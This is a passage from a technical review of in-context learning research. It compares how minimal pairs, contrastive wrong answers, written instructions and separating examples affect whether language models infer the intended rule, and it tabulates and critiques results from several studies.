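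| Player | Weapons, efficient success | Steps, efficient success | Weapons, stating the rule | Steps, stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Llama-4 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
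| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two best models matched people on weapons but did much worse on steps. They were also worse at stating the rule, much as text-davinci-002 had trouble naming its category. Only seven people took part, and none attempted every task. None of the six models is a leading system of late 2026, and a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on their output left little room for reasoning. The models also lost some points for reasons other than failing to find the rule, since GPT-5.4-mini did better on both groups of tasks when it could give the answer directly instead of acting it out over several turns.

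Zheng and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B on prompts with different numbers of accounts, from none to twice as many as needed to identify the rule. On most tasks, scores rose as the number of accounts approached the number needed. On four of the eight tasks, doubling that number brought no further improvement, which suggests that the right comparisons mattered more than extra examples.

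One weapon task had the opposite pattern, with scores that peaked before the accounts were sufficient and then fell. Here the models seem to have copied weapons from the accounts. Copying at random succeeds half the time when the right weapon is one of two in the prompt, but only a sixth of the time when it is one of six, so adding accounts can lower the score of a model that hasn't found the rule.

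### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that this often made models worse at finding hidden rules, even though it could help them compare examples. They gave eight models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed a mix of normal and invented rules. In one chess variant, a piece moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

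Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On the first invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while comparable reasoning models scored below 25%. The researchers read the reasoning in failed cases and found that the most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things like card suits and chess pieces. Models also generalised from too few moves and made up rules that the record did not support.

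The comparison is uneven, because two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters and a third was a "mini" version. It is also unclear how often the records determined the rules. The paper describes chess records of typically 10 to 12 moves, with eight pieces that each appear at least three times. If each move involves one piece, that would take at least 24 moves, so these figures cannot both be right.

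Jin and colleagues explain the failures with a simple model of how an error changes at each step:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise.

γ is how far a step shifts the model's current belief, and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses what is wrong with that belief. If γ is 0.5 and α is 0.8, the error shrinks to 60% of its size. If α is −0.2, the step is misleading and the error grows by 10%. The researchers conclude that the expected squared error falls until some best number of steps and then rises. With fixed γ and α, though, it either falls or rises steadily towards a limit, or grows without end if the steps are misleading. For it to fall and then rise requires something else, such as steps that become less relevant as the reasoning goes on.

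To remedy this, they kept the reasoning but controlled it. They told models to list the relevant pieces or cards, propose rules and check them against new cases, supplied worked examples without arithmetic, and limited the output to 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on invented rules by 20% to 40% in chess and dice, and the reasoning models overtook the others in most of the games.

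Hero's Journey also found more benefit from checking rules than from reasoning freely. Qwen3.5-27B's score on the size-and-color task rose from 0.42 to 0.87 with a method that makes the model propose a rule, test it against the accounts and revise it. ReAct, which alternates free reasoning with actions, gave no reliable benefit overall. Neither method reliably improved scores on the tasks about steps.

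Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) took checking much further in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*. In their 100 tasks, a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another, for example by removing duplicates and sorting the rest. A language model suggests 64 possible rules, condenses them to 8, and writes up to 8 programs for each. The system runs every program on the examples and sends back any errors for correction, so a single separating example can eliminate a wrong program, even a plausible one.

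This search learned about as many rules as people did, while models that wrote a program directly from the examples did much worse. It can take 257 calls to the language model per task. Checking also cannot help if the model never proposes the right rule. At least one of the 64 suggestions was correct in only 46% of trials, and the condensing step lost about a quarter of those. The later programming step made up for some of these failures, and the final program gave the right answer on a new list 62% of the time.

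## Minimal pairs placed in the prompt

In AmbiBench, whether the first few examples of a prompt made the task clear depended on chance. In practice, a prompt writer can leave less to chance by showing a text next to an edited version with the opposite label. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning*, tested such pairs with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model. They reused the film reviews and inference pairs that paid workers had edited in 2019.

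### Accidental patterns in a short prompt

Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two reviews. One praises *Titanic* as a well-made romantic film, and the other complains that watching a cartoon was a waste of time. The reviews differ in genre and formality as well as verdict, so at least three rules fit the labels. The researchers call it *demonstration bias* when a model infers the wrong rule from such examples. Their remedy is a pair such as "I like this movie, I never get tired of watching it" (positive) and "I hate this movie, I am very tired of watching it" (negative). Genre and formality are the same in both, so neither can explain the labels.

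Accidental patterns are common when a prompt is short. Suppose it contains two positive and two negative reviews, and half of all reviews have some feature unrelated to the verdict. There are 2⁴ = 16 equally likely ways for the feature to be present or absent in the four reviews. In two of them it matches the labels perfectly, because it occurs in both reviews with one label and in neither of the others. The chance of a perfect match is therefore 1/8. With ten independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is

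1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

Two minimal pairs reduce this to zero for every feature the editors leave unchanged, but twelve random reviews, six of each label, already reduce it to about 0.5%.

To find out what rules the model inferred, the researchers gave it four labelled reviews and asked it to write the instruction behind the labels. They collected 100 instructions for each of three kinds of prompt (random reviews, reviews with similar meanings, and edited pairs) and rated them by hand. The edited pairs produced clearly better instructions than the other two. Some bad instructions were too narrow, such as one that mentioned only comedies, and others too vague, such as one that asked for an "overall evaluation". The paper doesn't mention hiding the source of each instruction from the raters. The instructions are also indirect evidence, since AmbiBench's models could often sort sentences correctly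 even when they couldn't name the rule.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar reviews

The researchers then measured accuracy with 4, 8 and 12 demonstrations, using 500 test examples from each dataset. All the sentiment demonstrations came from IMDb, so the Yelp and Amazon reviews test whether the model can apply the rule to other kinds of text. The table gives accuracy in percent with 4 and 12 demonstrations.

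| Demonstrations | IMDb, 4 | IMDb, 12 | Yelp, 4 | Yelp, 12 | Amazon, 4 | Amazon, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.4 | 95.6 | 93.2 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 85.4 |
| Most similar to the test review | 95.2 | 96.3 | 90.4 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 81.6 |
| Most similar within each label | 95.4 | 96.3 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 84.4 |
| Random edited pairs | 93.4 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| Edited pairs similar to the test review | 94.0 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 90.2 |

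Random pairs did about as well as the same number of random demonstrations on IMDb, and better on Yelp and Amazon. The largest gain was 5.4 points on Amazon, or 27 more reviews right out of 500. A gain of two or three points on a test of this size could be chance, but the pairs did better in all six comparisons on Yelp and Amazon.

For natural language inference, the demonstrations came from SNLI. Random pairs beat random demonstrations by 0.1 to 3.5 points on the two parts of MNLI. On SNLI, they scored about a point lower with 4 and 8 demonstrations and 2.8 points higher with 12.

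As the number of random demonstrations rose from 4 to 12, accuracy on unfamiliar reviews fell by 2.2 points on Yelp and 1.4 on Amazon, although accidental patterns should have become rarer. The researchers explain the poor results of similar demonstrations by suggesting that the model picks up information specific to film reviews, and this may also be happening here. Adding more IMDb reviews would leave their link between genre and verdict intact, whereas the edits break it.

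### Isolating the verdict or balancing the prompt

An edited pair isolates the words that express the verdict. It also shows each film once with each label, which makes the labels equally frequent. Unedited examples could be balanced in the same way, so the gain might come from balance alone.

In the table, label balance seems to matter a great deal for similar demonstrations. Choosing the most similar reviews within each label, instead of from the whole set, raised accuracy on Yelp from 83.8% to 91.0% with 12 demonstrations. The paper doesn't report whether the random demonstrations had balanced labels. If the researchers drew four reviews from a large, evenly divided collection, the labels would split two and two only 37.5% of the time, and all four labels would match 12.5% of the time. Large imbalances become less likely with 12 demonstrations, yet the advantage of edited pairs grew on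 both outside sources. Unequal labels therefore probably don't explain the whole gain.

Balanced topics are harder to rule out as the explanation. A suitable control would pair a positive and a negative review of the same film by different people. The researchers illustrate their remedy with something close to this, two differently worded comments on *Spider-Man*, but they did not test such pairs separately. They also did not test edited reviews without their originals, which would show whether edited text makes a better demonstration on its own. Their results support using the pairs, but they don't show that minimal editing is why the pairs work.

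### A right answer beside a wrong one

Other researchers keep the question the same and vary the answer. For a mail filter, showing a wrong answer adds no information, because labelling a message "escalate" already rules out "no mark". When a task has many possible answers, a wrong one can show the model a mistake to avoid.

In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with chain-of-thought prompts, whose demonstrations include reasoning, as in Active-Prompt. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The correct explanation goes from 6 pages each time to 12 a week and then 624 a year. The wrong one uses the same equations in the wrong places and ends with 12 pages a year. A program can write wrong explanations by finding the numbers, equations or names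 in a correct one and shuffling them.

With four demonstrations, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 4 to 16 points higher on seven sets of questions when each correct explanation came with a wrong one than it did with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. However, that baseline was weak on three of the sets, where ordinary chain-of-thought prompts did worse than prompts with no reasoning. The researchers also compared five kinds of wrong explanation on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and Bamboogle, a set of factual questions. Scores are percentages.

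| Wrong explanation added | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| A logical mistake | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Numbers or names in the wrong places | 79.6 | 53.6 |
| Wording in the wrong order | 78.8 | 52.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers or names | 79.8 | 48.8 |
| Irrelevant wording | 80.2 | 49.6 |

The logical mistakes most resemble errors a model would make, but they helped least on both sets. The best result on GSM8K came from irrelevant wording, as when the answer to a question about chocolates talks about the length of someone's hair. Such an explanation doesn't clearly teach a model to avoid any specific mistake. The added explanations also made the prompts longer, and Chia and colleagues did not compare these longer prompts with ordinary prompts of the same length.

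Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues made that comparison in *No Need for Explanations* (2025), using real mistakes by weaker models. They gave seven models prompts containing eight mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer followed by a right one. These prompts did better than prompts with eight correct answers alone in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. They also did better than prompts of about the same length, with correct answers to fourteen different questions, in over 80% of combinations.

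The pairs' average gain over eight correct answers was 1.6 points for solving new problems, 4.4 for correcting wrong answers and 5.6 for judging whether an answer was right. The last two tasks favor the pairs, because a prompt with only correct answers never shows the model a wrong one. The pairs' advantage over fourteen questions was also less consistent for solving problems. On ASDiv, a set of varied school problems, the pairs did better with five of the seven models but scored half a point lower on average.

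*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) describes another use of wrong answers, which is to search for further correct examples to put in the prompt.

#### Matching a preferred style

In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) use the same idea for preferences that are hard to put into words. They show a model a question with a preferred and a less preferred answer and ask it to write a preferred answer to a new question. Some pairs came from cooking and Reddit forums, where votes determined which answer was preferred. ChatGPT wrote others in contrasting styles.

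The next table compares one pair with two preferred answers to different questions, which take up about as much of the prompt. The scores measure how close GPT-4's new answers were in meaning to the preferred ones, with a maximum of 1. In the last column, GPT-4 also analysed the difference between the pair's two answers before writing its own.

| Contrast | Two preferred answers | One pair | One pair with analysis |
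|---|---|---|---|
| Funny or serious | 0.624 | 0.609 | 0.616 |
| Concise or detailed | 0.809 | 0.828 | 0.875 |
| British or American | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.813 |

The pair helped clearly with length, slightly with national style and not at all with humor. In another test, GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing five given words. It succeeded 90.0% of the time with two correct examples, 92.3% with one pair and 94.3% with a pair and an analysis. Gao and Das did not ask it to analyse the two correct examples, so the 94.3% figure includes the effect of the extra analysis step.

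Using the model's own unprompted answer as the less preferred example worked about as well as using a human one. The researchers point out that people may vote down a reply for being rude, which chatbots seldom are. The model's own answer is more likely to have the faults it needs to correct, such as a lack of emotion or detail.

These answer pairs are much looser contrasts than a review and a copy with a few words edited. A popular forum answer can differ from an unpopular one in length, tone and content, so one pair leaves many possible explanations for the preference. The answer pairs also show which of two outputs is better for the same input, whereas the edited review shows which change to the input alters the correct output.

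### Pairs in newer models

The closest recent test is by Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*. Models had to decide whether a Turkish verb has its literal meaning or is part of an idiomatic phrase. In one minimal pair, Ali gives Ayşe either a pen (*kalem*) or inspiration (*ilham*), and only the second phrase is idiomatic. They tested three open models on 49 idiomatic sentences, 49 literal ones with the same verbs and 49 unrelated ones. The table shows the percentage correct with no examples, with one idiomatic and one literal example per verb pattern, and with a larger set of such examples.

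| Model and prompt | Idiomatic | Literal, same verbs | Unrelated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.0 | 95.9 | 98.0 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one of each | 87.8 | 28.6 | 46.9 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, larger set | 87.8 | 61.2 | 51.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no examples | 6.1 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one of each | 83.7 | 73.5 | 89.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, larger set | 85.7 | 75.5 | 91.8 | 84.4 |
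| Qwen2.5-14B, no examples | 12.2 | 85.7 | 91.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one of each | 49.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, larger set | 71.4 | 98.0 | 87.8 | 85.7 |

Llama's best overall score is no better than the 66.7% a model would get by never answering "idiomatic". One example of each kind made Llama call most sentences idiomatic, including more than half of the unrelated ones. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the examples mainly changed how readily the models answered "idiomatic". That can't be the whole explanation for Qwen2.5, which improved on both idiomatic and literal sentences.

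The experiment has no prompt in which the idiomatic and literal examples use unrelated verbs, so it can't show whether matching the examples helped. All three models are also small by the standards of late 2026. No one seems to have compared minimal pairs with an equal number of unmatched examples, with labels balanced in both sets, on a leading model from 2025 or 2026.

### Placement, order and the cost of a pair

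Fan and colleagues do not say how they ordered their pairs or whether they kept partners together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Debiasing In-Context Learning by Instructing LLMs How to Follow Demonstrations* that order can matter a great deal. The studies of answer pairs don't show which answer should come first. Chia and colleagues put the right one first, Alazraki and colleagues put the wrong one first, and neither team tested the reverse.

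Keeping partners next to each other makes the contrast easy to find, but it can also introduce a rival rule. If every pair starts with its positive text, the labels alternate, and "give the opposite of the previous label" fits every example after the first. Reversing some of the pairs rules this out. Twelve demonstrations can be ordered in about 479 million ways, or 6! × 2⁶ = 46,080 if the six pairs stay together. That is too many to test, but trying a few orders can show whether a result depends on the order.

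A pair also takes up two places in the prompt for one topic. Twelve demonstrations cover six films if they are edited pairs, compared with up to twelve if they are random reviews. This reduced variety lowered scores by almost nothing on IMDb and about a point on SNLI in the shorter prompts. Writing the pairs takes little work when a prompt needs only six. In 2023, the researchers considered it infeasible to generate them automatically. Language models can now write the edits. Many of these edits fail, but a person can check six pairs in a few minutes.

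Longer prompts sometimes reduce the need for minimal pairs. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 to 300 examples sampled from each dataset. Even if two rules agree on 99% of inputs, 300 random examples will probably include one that separates them, but the model would have to notice about three such examples among the 300.

A model may not use separating examples even when there are many more of them. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on sequences of up to 512 labelled Waterbirds photographs. About 50 photographs in a full sequence showed a bird on the wrong background. The network memorised the task during training and ignored the examples, so it did no better on the hardest group with 512 examples than with 2. The researchers then scrambled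 the numbers representing each image, differently for each sequence, which forced the network to rely on the examples. It still did about 5 points worse on the hardest group than on birds with their usual backgrounds. This network had only 80 million parameters and no training on text, so a large language model might make better use of the same proportion of contrasts.

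## Instructions, explanations and separating examples compared on GPT-3

An employee could state the mail filter's rule at the top of the prompt, or follow each example with a sentence explaining its label, instead of writing contrasts. Si and colleagues tested all three methods on the same tasks and models, so their results allow a direct comparison between separating examples and a rule in words.

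### Sixteen examples that fit either of two rules

Each prompt contained 16 texts, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, and two features predicted the labels equally well. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the model could use either the sentiment or the type of review. The researchers then tested it on 1,200 texts for which the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They calculated the h-accuracy for each feature (the share of answers that match it) and averaged it over three random samples of prompt texts.

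The models were two versions of GPT-3 from the AmbiBench tests, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which was trained further to follow instructions. The four tasks came from existing datasets. Each task has a usual feature, the one the dataset's labels record, and the researchers paired it with several alternatives. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that followed the usual feature when nothing in the prompt favored it.

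| Task | Usual feature | Some of the alternatives | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | positive or negative verdict | source, length, final punctuation | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Inference pairs | whether the hypothesis follows | genre, word overlap, negation | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | the answer | question word, passage length | 38.2 | 73.4 |
| Online comments | whether the comment is toxic | gender, race or religion mentioned | 45.8 | 45.9 |

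Both models nearly always sorted reviews by verdict. On inference pairs and questions, davinci usually followed the alternative feature, and it sorted by genre rather than entailment 88.5% of the time. Text-davinci-002 tended to follow the usual feature on both tasks, which Si and colleagues suggest may be because its extra training had included similar tasks. They found no clear preference on the comments on average, but some individual results did show one. For instance, davinci went by words in capitals rather than toxicity 67.6% of the time.

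Someone who wanted to sort reviews by source would therefore have found that text-davinci-002 got only 7.6% of the test reviews right.

### Four ways to change the model's choice

The researchers tried four remedies. To make a model sort reviews by their final punctuation mark, for example, they could do any one of the following:

- Ask "End punctuation?" after each review and use "period" and "other" as the labels instead of 0 and 1.
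- Begin the prompt with an instruction to answer 1 if the review ends with an exclamation mark and 0 if it ends with a period.
- Follow each review with a fixed explanation, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- Replace eight of the 16 reviews with ones on which verdict and punctuation disagree, and label those by punctuation.

The next table shows how far each remedy moved the models towards the alternative feature, averaged over all tasks and features. The first row is h-accuracy in percent, and the others are changes in percentage points.

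| Remedy | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Eight separating examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Separating examples helped the base model most, while an instruction made its results slightly worse. For text-davinci-002, the instruction beat the examples by 3.1 points. Most of that lead comes from the online comments, where the instruction gained 22.9 points and the examples gained 14.2. On the other three tasks, the two differed by at most 1.5 points. With only three samples of demonstrations, a gap that small could easily be chance.

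Neither remedy was reliable. The model text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature 54.7% of the time with the instruction and 51.6% of the time with separating examples. A model that always answered 1 would have scored 50%.

Explanations worked best for text-davinci-002, but they combine several kinds of help. They name the feature 16 times and give its value in each text. They also lead the model to write a similar sentence about the test text before it answers, so it has to check the right feature first. The label words overlap with instructions too, since a question such as "End punctuation?" already names the feature.

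The researchers also tried to steer the models towards the usual feature, leaving out the reviews because both models already classified them by verdict. An instruction added 1.6 points for davinci and 12.2 for text-davinci-002, while separating examples added 12.9 and 9.4. The 12.9-point gain took davinci only from 39.5% to 52.4%, so the examples stopped it from following the wrong feature but didn't get it to follow the right one. The paper's average gain for explanations with text-davinci-002, 6.9 points, doesn't match its detailed results, which show gains of at least 8.6 points on every task.

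### Features that were easy or hard to switch to

These averages combine very different results. The table gives the percentage of answers in which text-davinci-002 followed the feature it was supposed to use. The first four features compete with entailment in inference pairs, and the last three with the verdict in reviews.

| Intended feature | No remedy | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Separating examples |
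|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 34.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Hypothesis shorter than premise | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Word overlap | 39.2 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length of the review | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
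| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

For genre, the instruction added 42.0 points and the separating examples added 37.3. For word overlap, the instruction lowered the score by 3.8 points, while the examples raised it by 12.7. For negation, the instruction added 28.7 points and the examples added 0.7. A prompt writer therefore can't tell from the overall averages which remedy will work better for a particular feature.

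Si and colleagues conclude that the remedies work best when the model already tends to use the intended feature or has no strong bias, and that none of them reliably overcomes a strong bias. The last three rows support the second point, but they also show that the strength of the bias doesn't fully explain the results. Text-davinci-002 used the verdict of a review rather than its source 92.4% of the time, and eight separating examples almost completely reversed this, while the same number had hardly any effect on punctuation.

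The researchers also distinguish features that relate to a text's meaning, such as genre, from features such as length and word overlap, which are harder for a model to recognise. This distinction fits most of the table. Label words seem to work when they resemble something in the text, as "government" and "fiction" do. The most extreme case is a task about whether a question begins with a form of "be" or "do". Using "be" and "do" as the labels raised the rate at which text-davinci-002 followed the question word from 20.3% to 99.9%, while an instruction lowered it from 20.3% to 16.5%.

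Some instructions may also have failed because of their wording. In the review-length instruction, the question is whether the review is longer than 40 words, but the model is supposed to answer 1 if it is shorter. The negation instruction has the same reversal, but it worked better than any other remedy for that feature.

Training a model to follow instructions did not make it more responsive to examples. After seeing separating examples on reviews, davinci followed every alternative feature more often than the instruction-trained text-davinci-002 did. The difference was largest for length (64.8% against 23.9%) and punctuation (26.9% against 2.0%).

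### How much one separating example is worth

With eight separating examples in the prompt, the verdict predicts only half of the 16 labels correctly, so a classifier that learned from those labels alone would have no reason to use it. Si and colleagues suggest that a prompted model partly recognises a task it has already learned instead of learning how the texts relate to the labels.

One way to describe this is as a weighing of evidence. Suppose the model considers two rules, the intended one and a rival. By Bayes' theorem,

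new odds = old odds × L × rⁿ,

where the odds are those of the intended rule against the rival. L is how many times more probable the instruction is under the intended rule, r is the same ratio for one separating example, and n is the number of separating examples. Examples on which the rules agree don't change the odds. A strong feature bias means that the old odds are very low.

We can roughly estimate r from the text-davinci-002 results by treating the share of answers that follow a feature as the model's probability for that rule. For the source of a review, eight examples raised the share from 7.6% to 99.3%, so each multiplied the odds by about 2.5. For punctuation, eight examples raised the share from 0.9% to 2.0%, so each multiplied the odds by only about 1.1. At that rate, the model would need about 47 separating examples to reach even odds. The instruction about punctuation multiplied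 the odds by nearly 20, about as much as 30 such examples would.

The researchers tried each remedy separately, so the study can't show the combined effect of an instruction and contrasts. These extrapolations suggest what it might be, but nobody has checked them. If the two effects multiply, as in the formula, text-davinci-002 would follow the punctuation rule a little under 30% of the time with both. The effects may not be independent, though. An instruction that names punctuation could make the model notice what the examples have in common, and each example would then have a larger effect.

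Minimal pairs might also have made each example more useful. The eight replacements were separate texts rather than edits of the other examples, so they differed from them in topic, wording and length. Si and colleagues did not test pairs of reviews that differ only in their final punctuation.

A more general version of this argument comes from Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. They consider a learner that infers which of several familiar tasks a prompt describes, and they prove that with enough demonstrations

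error ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε,

where N is the number of demonstrations and ε is the gap between the ideal learner and the actual model. The rival that is hardest to tell apart from the intended task determines α. A single instruction affects only β, which stays the same as N grows, so enough informative examples eventually outweigh a badly worded one. Copying an instruction next to every example doesn't add evidence, because the copies are not independent.

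The theorem assumes that the demonstrations distinguish the tasks, so it doesn't apply to 16 examples that all fit both rules. It also doesn't specify how many examples are enough, and to cover an instruction unlike anything in pretraining, it needs further assumptions about how the model treats that instruction.

Newer models may be able to give more weight to examples that make the task clear. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) mixes ambiguous and unambiguous examples in one prompt and varies their positions. Attention heads are components that control which parts of the prompt a model draws on. The paper reports that some of the heads involved in inferring the task shift towards the unambiguous examples.

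### Instructions that the examples contradict

The examples in these prompts always agreed with the instruction. In practice they may not, because someone has mislabelled a message or changed the instruction but not the examples. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested an extreme version of this with 13 newer models. A user asks the model to answer every question in a certain way, such as with the single word "USA" or by translating the question into Russian. The conversation continues with 1 to 50 prewritten answers in which the assistant says "EU" or translates into French instead. The model then answers a new question itself.

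The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over 12 conversation lengths, half of which had eight or fewer contradictory answers. It also gives the shortest length at which the model followed the instruction at most half the time.

| Model | Fixed phrase, average | Fixed phrase, half or less | Full response, average | Full response, half or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
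| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | never | 70 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |

Even one or two contradictory answers could override a clear instruction in these models. General ability did not predict which models would resist on fixed phrases, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.3 did so well. On full responses, models that scored higher on an instruction-following test tended to resist more, but the link fell just short of statistical significance.

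The models' existing preferences mattered here as well. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but followed instructions to say the opposite only 6% of the time. Most other models showed a much smaller difference. So a strong preference can make a current model resist a written rule, as text-davinci-002 resisted sorting reviews by punctuation.

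Fixed phrases were easier to override than full responses. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two more kinds of task. One required a single word that depended on the question ("science" or "humanities"), and the models were about as easy to sway as with fixed phrases. The other required a few sentences on a set topic whatever the question, and the models resisted at least as well as on the original full-response tasks. Producing varied output therefore seems to help models resist more than attending to the question does.

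Classification prompts might be vulnerable too, since their labels are also single words. But every contradictory answer in the experiment was the same word, so a model could go wrong simply by copying it. A prompt that mixes "escalate" and "no mark" has no constant answer to copy, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often wrong examples would override a rule there.

Reasoning before the answer helped a great deal in both models tested with it. GPT-5.2 went from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on full responses. (The paper gives both 10% and 17% for the same model without reasoning on fixed phrases.) Hermes-4 70B, an open model, went from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases, but it still made some mistakes even when its reasoning was right. In one case it concluded that it should say "USA" and then said "EU". In another it noticed that all the earlier translations were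 in French and decided that the user must have written "Russian" by mistake. That inference is not unreasonable after 43 French answers without a complaint. When an instruction and its examples disagree, either could be the mistake, so the model has to guess unless the prompt writer resolves the conflict.

#### A single sentence after the instruction

An instruction can lose its effect after a single sentence, even one that isn't presented as an example. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another and then asked it to complete a sentence. If told to read "letter" as "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." with "letter". Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59%.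 The researchers then added another sentence between the instruction and the sentence to complete.

| Instruction | Added sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | the model prefers "mouse" again |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | the instruction has less effect |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | the model's preferred word switches |

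The added sentences had almost no effect without an instruction, so the reversals depended on how the sentence and the instruction interacted. The ordinary sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" undid the instruction to say "letter" for that animal. The same could happen in a prompt that gives a familiar label a special meaning and then uses it in the ordinary way. The evidence comes from a single model of modest size that answered without reasoning, and the pairs reuse the same 30 words, so it shows that a newer model can behave like this but not how common the problem is.

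#### One wrong example among several right ones

Examples can also contradict one another. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four small open models up to eight demonstrations of a hidden rule and made one of them wrong. One task was to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used, and the other was to learn the meanings of invented words. The single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58 points in the arithmetic task. The drop depended on the wrong example's position in the prompt, and it persisted even when the other seven examples were correct.

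When the wrong example caused Qwen3-4B to answer incorrectly in the arithmetic task, the model used that example's operation 81% of the time. Measurements inside the models showed traces of both rules in the middle layers and a choice between them only in the last layers. Switching off a few attention heads that responded strongly to the conflict improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% for Qwen3-4B.

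One example out of eight could thus mislead these models, although eight out of 16 hardly changed how text-davinci-002 treated punctuation. The difference is probably due to the models' preferences before they saw any examples. Jiao and colleagues chose tasks on which their models did no better than chance without demonstrations, so a wrong example had no established preference to overcome. On the reviews, text-davinci-002 already strongly preferred to go by the verdict. A mislabelled contrast is therefore likely to do most damage to the mail filter when the company's rule is unfamiliar to the model, which is also when a correct one should help most. Jiao and colleagues' four models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown, and their prompts had no written rule that could have shown which example was wrong.
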